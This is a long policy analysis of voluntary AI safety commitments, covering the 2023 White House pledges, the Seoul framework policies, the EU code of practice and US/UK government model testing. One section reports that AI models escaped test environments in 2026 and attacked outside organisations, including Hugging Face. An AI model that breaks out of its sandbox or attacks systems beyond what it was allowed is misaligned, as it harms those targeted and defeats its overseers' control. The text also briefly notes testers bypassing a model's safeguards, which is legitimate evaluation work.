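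Signing probably had its clearest effect on what companies published. Google in 2023 and Salesforce in 2024 released accounts of their progress on the commitments, and Anthropic set up a web page matching its actions to each promise. Nobody would have written these without the commitments. These documents made the companies easier to check, though some of the claims in them were doubtful. Meta, for instance, counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with governments and other companies, which the researchers did not accept.

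### After the change of administration

In November 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Salesforce replied in general terms about working with government or building AI responsibly. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article reports no answer from the other seven.

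Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but this did not cancel the commitments. The companies had made them separately and intended to keep them "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The text does not specify whose regulations count, so a company could argue that European or state law has replaced some of the promises, and a critic could reply that no federal law has.

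More immediately, the White House had lost interest in checking whether companies kept the commitments. It had never set up a system to monitor them, and the new administration had no stake in its predecessor's project. Of the six companies in the September 2026 accord, all but SpaceX had also signed the 2023 commitments.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may face a deception case as well as a negligence suit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's usual test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

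The Federal Trade Commission has brought charges against companies for breaking promises that no law required them to make. In 2011 Google settled charges that included misrepresenting its compliance with Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for protecting Europeans' data. In 2014 TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals, paid $200,000 to settle charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

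So breaking one of the 2023 commitments could count as deception, but many would make poor cases. "Protecting children" is too vague to prove false. A promise to publish a safety report with each major new model is much clearer, although the company could argue that a particular model fell outside the commitments' scope. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers. A promise of outside testing might well lead a hospital to choose an AI system, but few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer guards the model's weights.

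The FTC can more easily prosecute a company for a false statement of fact than for a broken promise. If a company says that outside experts tested its model when they did not, the statement is false from the start. A company that promised such tests in 2023 and dropped them in 2025 can say that it changed its mind, especially if it announced the change. The FTC would have a better case if the company stopped quietly while its website still advertised the promise.

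The penalties are limited too. For a first offence the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. Consumers cannot sue under the Act, though many state consumer laws let them bring similar claims. The FTC also chooses its cases, and an administration that dislikes the commitments is unlikely to want it to enforce them. In July 2023, just after the FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI, two academics, Emily Bender and Brandie Nonnecke, told Tech Brew (2023) that they expected little from the commitments but saw the FTC as an effective regulator.

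Deception law also gives companies a reason to say less. A company that describes its security in detail earns points in Wang and colleagues' scoring, but the FTC can act on any false statement in the description. Publishing nothing scores zero and avoids that risk. Compulsory progress reports would remove this advantage of silence, and the FTC could check what companies wrote in them.

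## The Seoul commitments and the safety policies companies wrote for themselves

The 2023 White House commitments set no dates and left open what a company should do when a test revealed a danger. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which dealt with both problems. Sixteen companies agreed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety policy, and the original sixteen had to do so by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

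### What the companies promised

The policy had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and describe what the company would do if a model reached one. Under AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the company would not develop or deploy a model at all if nothing could keep its risk below the threshold. Companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing their models.

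Each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate". It could also change its approach later if it published its reasons. This permission covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments, including the promise to stop.

No country enforced the commitments. During the 2024 British election campaign, Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. But TIME notes reports from February 2025 that Britain had delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. The threat of a British law was therefore fading in the month the companies' policies were due.

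### Who published a policy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety policies before they signed the Seoul commitments. Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI released their first ones around the Paris summit, as Wildeford noted from Paris at the time. Five companies publishing so close to the deadline is fairly good evidence that the commitments affected whether and when companies published, but not that they had any other effect.

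The table combines two reviews from December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records whether each policy contains capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. The scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the policies on 65 criteria.

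| Signatory | First policy | Missing elements | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Before Seoul | None | 34% |
| OpenAI | Before Seoul | None | 33% |
| G42 | Around Paris | None | 24% |
| Meta | Around Paris | None | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Before Seoul | None | 20% |
| Microsoft | Around Paris | None | 18% |
| Amazon | Around Paris | Halting development | 18% |
| xAI | Draft around Paris, final in August 2025 | Halting development | 16% |
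| Nvidia | By early 2025 | Thresholds, halting deployment | 16% |
| Magic | By early 2025 | Halting deployment | 11% |
| Naver | By early 2025 | Thresholds, halting development | 10% |
| Cohere | By early 2025 | All three | 8% |

The other eight signatories had published no such policy by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with nothing at all: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

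Of the 20 signatories, 12 published a policy, but only six included all three elements at the core of the Seoul promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had already concluded in February 2025 that most of the original 16 signatories had failed to keep some part of that promise.

### What the reviewers found missing

The median score in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* was 18%. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. None specified both the likelihood and the severity of harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. Most policies also set vague thresholds, such as "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon.

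Companies may not be to blame for some of these gaps, because methods for estimating AI risks are immature. Even a policy that combined the best existing answer on every criterion would score only 39% for risk analysis. It would score 75% for governance, where the median score was 20%. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so most AI companies could have promised them too.

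The reviewers scored what companies promised, not what they did, and marked down words such as "may". A careful company with a short policy could therefore score badly. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the review, had also helped write the policy of G42, which came third. Rankings based on more than the policies differ. The review put Meta just above Google DeepMind, while the AI Lab Watch assessment gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

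### xAI's draft and its successors

For the Paris deadline, xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft that applied only to models "not currently in development". Its thresholds were placeholders. For Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, the draft gave the limit as "X%", with 30% as an example. The best model at the time scored 35%. The draft said safeguards were adequate "only if" Grok, xAI's model, stayed within the limits. A limit of 30% would therefore have required xAI to make Grok refuse or fail tasks that a rival model could already do.

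xAI's safety policy had an X where a threshold should have been, so the company had not done what it promised in Seoul. It said it would release an updated version within three months but missed that deadline too (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). In July it released Grok 4 without a safety report.

xAI (2025) published the final policy on 20 August. In some ways it was better than the draft. It covered current models, and it had two real limits. Grok had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which checks whether a model lies under pressure. The second limit is very loose, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass.

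Other promises became weaker or disappeared. The final policy dropped the limits on hacking and virology skills, along with the "only if" sentence. The draft had committed xAI to testing by outside experts, while the final policy said only that xAI "may" give such experts unredacted documents. The draft also said xAI "would immediately notify" the police in an emergency, but the final version said it "may notify" them if it decides this is warranted.

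*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's hacking thresholds. This was embarrassing for xAI, but it didn't break a promise, because the draft offered those figures only as examples. xAI said it revised the policy because it is hard to anticipate how people will use AI, and that it would keep adjusting its approach. It did not explain the individual changes, although the Seoul commitments include doing so.

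Two later versions reflect new laws. In December 2025, xAI (2025) kept both numerical limits and adopted California's legal definition of catastrophic risk. In June 2026, xAI (2026) rewrote the policy in the language of the EU code of practice. The new version covers more dangers, including large-scale manipulation, and promises a full risk assessment at least once a year. xAI also says it "will only proceed" with a model if it judges the risks acceptable. That commitment is firmer than anything in the August policy, but xAI dropped the numerical limits, so outsiders have no published standard for checking its judgement.

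### Google and the timing of a safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and within days offered it to all its free users, without a report on its safety tests. On 3 April a Google executive, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model but considered the release "experimental", and that it would publish the results when it fully launched the model. Fortune (2025) then asked whether the British or American testing bodies had examined the model, and Google did not answer.

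The first report, known as a model card, came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and had only a short section on safety. A 17-page update on 28 April reported "significant" but not yet dangerous advances in areas such as hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI had tested the model. But it told TIME that it had given UK AISI access only after the release.

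The commitments do not define deployment or set a deadline for safety reports. They require companies to assess risks before deploying a model, which Google said it had done, and call for outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Even PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, accused Google of breaking only the "spirit" of that paragraph in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. PauseAI has a much stronger case that Google broke the promise to explain how governments take part. Google avoided a direct question about this in April and did not answer it until August, when the information was of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust the new model.

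Other companies used similar gaps. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model" and that its other models were more capable. That may well have been true, but OpenAI itself decided which of its models the promise covered.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

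Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the earliest policy of this kind. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. METR's *Published company policies* dates version 3.0 to February 2026 and lists three more revisions by May. Version 3 removed Anthropic's commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did.

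The older promise already had an exception. If a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. In that case it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.

Anthropic published its reasons for the change at length. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* links the revision to the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. If a finding would force a company to stop work, the people writing the assessment are under great pressure not to reach it. They may be more candid if the finding leads to a milder response. This argument is plausible, but milder consequences also give the company less reason to develop safeguards in time.

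Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure better than xAI did because it explained itself. This meant it could remove what was probably the most protective part of its policy and still comply. It still kept its lead over its competitors. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave it the highest overall grade, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Mistral came last.

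### How a kept promise can protect less

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, promises not to release a model that completes more than 40% of a set of hacking tasks until it has added strong safeguards. Its next model completes 55%, and the safeguards would take three months to build. Larkfield could wait, or it could publish a new policy with a limit of 60%, say that the old test had become too easy, and release the model the next morning. The release would comply with the policy in force at the time. Larkfield's explanation might be true, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether it was.

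Even an unsafe developer can sign the Seoul text if it writes its own terms, because it can make them easy to meet. A signature is therefore weak evidence of safety. The policy a company writes can be better evidence, because readers can compare it with other companies' policies and with earlier versions.

Google DeepMind's framework also became less specific between its second and third versions. The second named three internal councils that would review decisions, while the third mentions only an "appropriate governance function". The third also drops the example of a doubling in pace from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and it now lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

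Such comparisons can weaken standards even if every company keeps its promises. For example, two developers might each promise to add no more than 10% to the risk already posed by the other's latest model. If they take turns releasing models and each uses its full allowance, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, reasonably replies that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company while less careful ones go ahead. That is a good argument for common rules, which no company can create alone.

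### What adaptable policies are good for

Nobody knew in 2023 which tests or thresholds would work, so a company that could never revise its policy would have had to keep its early mistakes or promise almost nothing. Publishing the policies also lets companies copy each other. A policy that combined the best existing answer on each criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. xAI, despite its low score, published the most detailed account of the steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. Companies outside the leading five had the best answer on 16 of the 65 criteria, although they may find it easier to make ambitious promises because fewer people check whether they keep them.

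Legislators learned from the policies too. It took about two years to get from the first company's policy to a state law requiring one.

### When publishing became a duty

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, including their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also forbids materially false statements about how the company manages these risks, and fines can reach $1 million per violation. Developers that materially change their framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes the Seoul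 promise to give reasons a legal duty.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The law gives oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency Maria Vullo headed when she pressured insurers over the NRA. In the same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which put the New York and California laws in some doubt. xAI still published the California version of its safety policy before the end of the year.

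Once every large developer has to publish a policy, publishing one reveals almost nothing about a developer's safety. The contents become more reliable, because a company can be fined for ignoring them or lying about following them. But neither law sets a minimum level of safety, and the risk of a fine gives companies a reason to write vaguer rules. A court can check a limit of 1 in 20 more easily than a promise to keep risks "acceptable". xAI removed its numbers in 2026, which fits this incentive, but the law may not have been the reason, since xAI had kept them in the version it wrote for California.

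The fines are also small. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, a tenth of what a serious flaw cost the developer in delays in the earlier example. A company may worry more about bad publicity and the attention of a state attorney general.

Promises that go beyond the law are still informative, because a company could have left them out. California does not require an outside audit, for instance, but before its 2026 revision, Anthropic's policy promised an outside review about once a year. That review covered only whether the company had followed its own procedures, not whether they worked.

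## The EU code of practice: a voluntary code backed by binding law

In Europe the law came before the voluntary code. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. About three weeks earlier, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had published a code of practice setting out how developers could meet those duties. Developers can choose not to adopt the code, but they are still legally bound by the duties.

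### How the code fits the law

Article 53 of the Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU, including foreign companies. Providers must document how their models work, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of the most advanced models, which might cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with a biological attack or escaping human control. As AI Safety Newsletter's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* points out, the Act requires these providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but doesn't specify how. A provider could therefore work hard on safety and still not know whether it was complying.

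The code's transparency and copyright chapters add detail to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter adds detail to Article 55. The European Parliament's research service counts 40 measures in the code, five of them on copyright (EPRS, 2025). One copyright measure requires a company that collects material from the web to identify and respect notices in which owners reserve their rights.

Independent experts wrote the code. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

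### What the Commission offered

The European Commission invited developers to sign by promising "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden". It said in its *General FAQ* that, for signatories, it would "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code". If a company signed but needed time to carry out every measure, the Commission would assume it was acting in good faith. Signatories also gained a say in how the code works in practice. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others had joined a group, led by the Commission's AI Office, that coordinates on guidance.

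Companies that do not sign the code must show compliance by "other adequate means". The Commission expects them to explain their methods, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing what they do with what the code recommends. Even a company that rejects the code may therefore have to measure itself against it. The Commission says these companies "may also be subject to a larger number of requests for information", and to more requests for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they are complying.

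The law firm William Fry's commentary, *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, warned that this could create a "two-tier system" in which only signatories had a year's protection. The advantage was limited because the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were on the first list of signatories. The Commission's latest list has 21 that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Commission does not explain why the list is shorter, though signatories may withdraw at any time.

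Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". According to *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), he complained of "legal uncertainties for model developers" and of measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It singled out the copyright provisions as over-reach. xAI must now show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties in some other way.

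Some companies that signed had doubts too. Google said it would sign but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, and the current one has none of the leading Chinese developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are absent. So are Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, although those three had joined the Seoul commitments, which no country enforced. They may not have wanted a regulator to check their compliance, as one would under the code, or they may have too little business in Europe to gain much from signing.

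European testers can still examine a model whose developer stays off the list. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. Anyone can download the Chinese models' weights, so the testers do not need the developers' agreement.

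### What each choice reveals

A developer can avoid the burden of an ordinary voluntary programme by refusing to join, but if it refuses to sign the EU code, it must still obey the Act. Signing therefore adds only the burden the code imposes beyond the developer's own way of complying.

Suppose a safe developer would spend €4 million complying in its own way and another €2 million answering the extra questions put to non-signatories, for a total of €6 million. If following the code costs €5 million, the developer signs. If the copyright chapter raises that cost to €8 million, it refuses, although its models are just as safe.

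An unsafe developer may be more willing to sign than a safe one. Extra model evaluations might cost it €6 million instead of €2 million, because testers would find more problems. Refusing would then cost it €10 million in total, so it would sign even if signing cost €8 million, while the safe developer would not. This reversal depends on the AI Office checking signatories lightly. The US Environmental Protection Agency significantly relaxed inspections only for self-reporting plants with good records, but the Commission offered its easier treatment to every signatory.

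The companies' choices do not closely match the quality of their published safety policies. The table compares these choices with the policies' scores in the December 2025 review.

| Developer | Chapters signed | Safety policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All | 34% |
| OpenAI | All | 33% |
| Meta | None | 21% |
| Google | All | 20% |
| Amazon | All | 18% |
| Microsoft | All | 18% |
| xAI | Safety and security | 16% |
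| Cohere | All | 8% |
| Mistral | All | No policy published |

Meta's policy scored slightly higher than those of three large companies that signed the whole code, and Mistral signed it all without having published a policy. The scores are based only on companies' promises, so Meta may still be less safe than most signatories, but its refusal to sign is weak evidence of that.

Copyright is an alternative explanation, since a company that trained its models on disputed material might not want to accept detailed rules about collecting more. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Meta, which could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI announced it would less than two weeks after Kaplan's statement. There is no deadline, so Meta could still do so. Meta may also object to the safety chapter, believe that its own approach satisfies the Act, or not want to endorse any part of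 a code it had publicly attacked.

xAI's choice is easier to interpret because it judged the chapters separately. The safety chapter was evidently worth signing and the other two were not, with copyright probably the main obstacle. But this does not show that xAI was strong on safety. When it announced its decision, its own safety policy was still the draft with an "X" in place of a threshold. It may have expected the chapter to be easy to satisfy, or planned to improve.

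Signing may have influenced xAI's June 2026 policy, which used the code's language. But xAI had to meet the Act's safety duties anyway, so it might have revised the policy even if it had not signed.

### What changed in August 2026

Before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the Commission could only ask companies for access to their models. According to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its newest model, while Anthropic had met officials at least four times without making a similar offer. The Next Web reported that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, for months before the company agreed in June. Both companies had signed the whole code, so signing did not predict how readily a company would give officials access.

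Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models "will become mandatory" in August, according to Pisonero Hernández. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and require specific changes. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover, which would be €600 million for a developer with sales of €20 billion. California's fines are much smaller. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that companies can be fined for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation.

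The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had taken a very cooperative approach until then. In Mätzler's view, the requests show that the office now expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

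In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen said the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models. It had not questioned others because it was already in close dialogue with them. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published a training data summary or had ignored its informal requests.

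By this account, the Commission chose companies based on what they had disclosed and how they had responded to officials, not on whether they had signed. Signing may still have helped indirectly, since signatories meet the AI Office in the task force and have more chances for close dialogue. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission sent more requests to non-signatories, as it had warned.

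The AI Office may also be too small to question every non-signatory closely. Only about 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes plans to use outside scientists and specialist firms to make up for the limited resources.

### Two signatories and the threat of an investigation

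OpenAI and Anthropic, the first companies publicly linked to a possible formal investigation, had both signed all three chapters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 31 July, two days before the enforcement powers began, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

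OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

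Signing therefore did not protect the companies from close questioning after a serious incident. The Commission had never promised that it would. It had offered to focus on whether signatories followed the code, and a breakout during testing is an obvious reason to ask. The Commission's handling of a similar incident at a company that refused to sign would better show whether signing brings any leniency.

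The Commission may also lack the power to punish companies for the breakouts. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the breakouts might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission will have to rely on voluntary cooperation to oversee testing, despite its new powers.

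### Published incentives and private requests

The Commission's warning to non-signatories resembles the FCC chairman's suggestion, in the family hour case, that licence renewal forms might include new questions. In both cases, a regulator attached an unwelcome consequence to refusing something voluntary.

However, the FCC was using its licensing power to influence programmes it had no authority to censor, whereas the European Commission was describing how it would check compliance with duties that EU legislators had already imposed. The Commission also published the same terms for every developer, while the networks negotiated theirs in private meetings. Under rules in force since 10 August 2026, which appear in Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a company facing a fine can see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings.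 Larkfield, the fictional developer, had no comparable formal way to respond when the ministry telephoned.

A published incentive can still put a company under great pressure, and a fine of 3% of turnover is larger than many private threats. But publication makes companies' choices easier to interpret, because outsiders know roughly what the consequences of refusing would be. They cannot know exactly, because the Commission said only that non-signatories "may" face more requests, and its willingness to act depends partly on relations with Washington. President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July 2026, according to The Next Web.

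The extra questions are reasonable if the AI Office needs them to check an unfamiliar method of compliance. They would become a penalty for refusing to sign if a company that had supplied a thorough gap analysis still received many more requests than a signatory with similar models. The AI Office could help outsiders check whether this is happening by publishing how many requests it sends to signatories and to non-signatories.

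Officials also still use private persuasion. Virkkunen said that some developers had avoided a formal request through close dialogue, while others were on the copyright list because they had ignored informal requests. A company that wants to avoid a formal request therefore still has good reason to cooperate with an informal one.

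## Government testing of models before release in the UK and the United States

British and American officials, unlike the European Commission, still need a developer's consent to test its model. Even a developer that has agreed to testing in general can release a particular model before the testers have seen it.

### The Bletchley undertakings

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. That November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where several governments and leading AI companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, backed a plan to test new models for dangerous abilities. Sunak said the testing would happen before release. The commitments were not binding, and they did not specify which models the companies would hand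 over or when.

In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given UK AISI access to new models before releasing them, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every country, and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

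Whether any company had broken its promise depends on which version of the promise is used. A company that gave the testers access a week after launch, but before other outsiders, could say it had given them "priority" access. The same delay would have broken the promise as Sunak summarised it at Bletchley, but his summary was firmer than what the companies had agreed to.

Cooperation improved later that year. Anthropic gave the British and American institutes an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before launching it in October 2024, and the institutes published a joint report in November, about four weeks after the launch. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using methods that were already public.

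### The American agreements and the call on Meta

The American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Its successor, CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI more than 20 months later, on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the new agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release. Developers may also supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do without them.

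Meta was now the only major American developer without an agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, relays a New York Times report that the administration had been privately pressing the company by email to submit its most capable models. Meta had not publicly confirmed the emails' contents, and the government had not disclosed them. Kuo (2026), in *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates*, describes tense negotiations between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department, but the quotation in Hale's (2026) title, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggests a deal was close.

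No announcement of a signed agreement appears to have followed. But Meta sent staff to discuss voluntary testing with Trump's advisers on 4 August, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the administration's new framework for reviewing models. If so, Meta accepted the principle of government review about six weeks after the Times story. That is less than a contract with CAISI or a promise to submit any particular model.

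None of these accounts mentions a penalty for refusing, but Meta could see that the government had used export controls that same month to take two Anthropic models off the market. Meta's reluctance is poor evidence that its models were unsafe, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had opposed government review of any company's models a month earlier.

### The order of 2 June 2026

The reviews that officials wanted Meta to accept came from a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a four-step process.

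1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
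4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often count them back from the public launch. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, plans to give its model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November. The government's access could begin on 1 September, 61 days before the public launch. Thirty days is a maximum, so Larkfield could offer three days and still be within the order's terms.

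The order then states that nothing in this section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to. Another clause preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, including powers to restrict exports and cancel contracts. Under a third, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer that officials had bullied into a review could therefore complain that they had ignored the president's policy, but could not sue them for ignoring it. The president can also revise the assurance that reviews are voluntary as easily as a company can revise a safety policy.

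### The version Trump shelved in May

Trump had planned to sign an almost identical order in late May. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House invited AI executives to the ceremony, then cancelled it after an overnight lobbying campaign by people including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he postponed the order because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to CBS News, which also reported that the White House never released the draft. He signed the new version less than two weeks after the cancelled ceremony (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

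Both versions ruled out licensing. The main change Lennett identifies is a shorter review, cut from 90 days to 30. The timing suggests that lobbying shortened it, though other officials may have wanted the cut too. Developers that later accepted the reviews did so on terms their own industry had helped to soften, so their acceptance reveals less about them than it would have in May.

Critics objected to the June order for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders said that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, referred to the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that officials could use open-ended orders to influence other aspects of AI, including content. Both objections could be right, because a review could find few dangers and still give officials a regular occasion to ask for other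 things.

### Ball and Frazier on why testing has to be voluntary

A month before the order, Ball and Frazier (2026) examined in *Kicking the Tires* whether the president could, without a new law, make developers submit their models. They considered three existing laws and quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act, because courts would probably not accept stretching either one that far.

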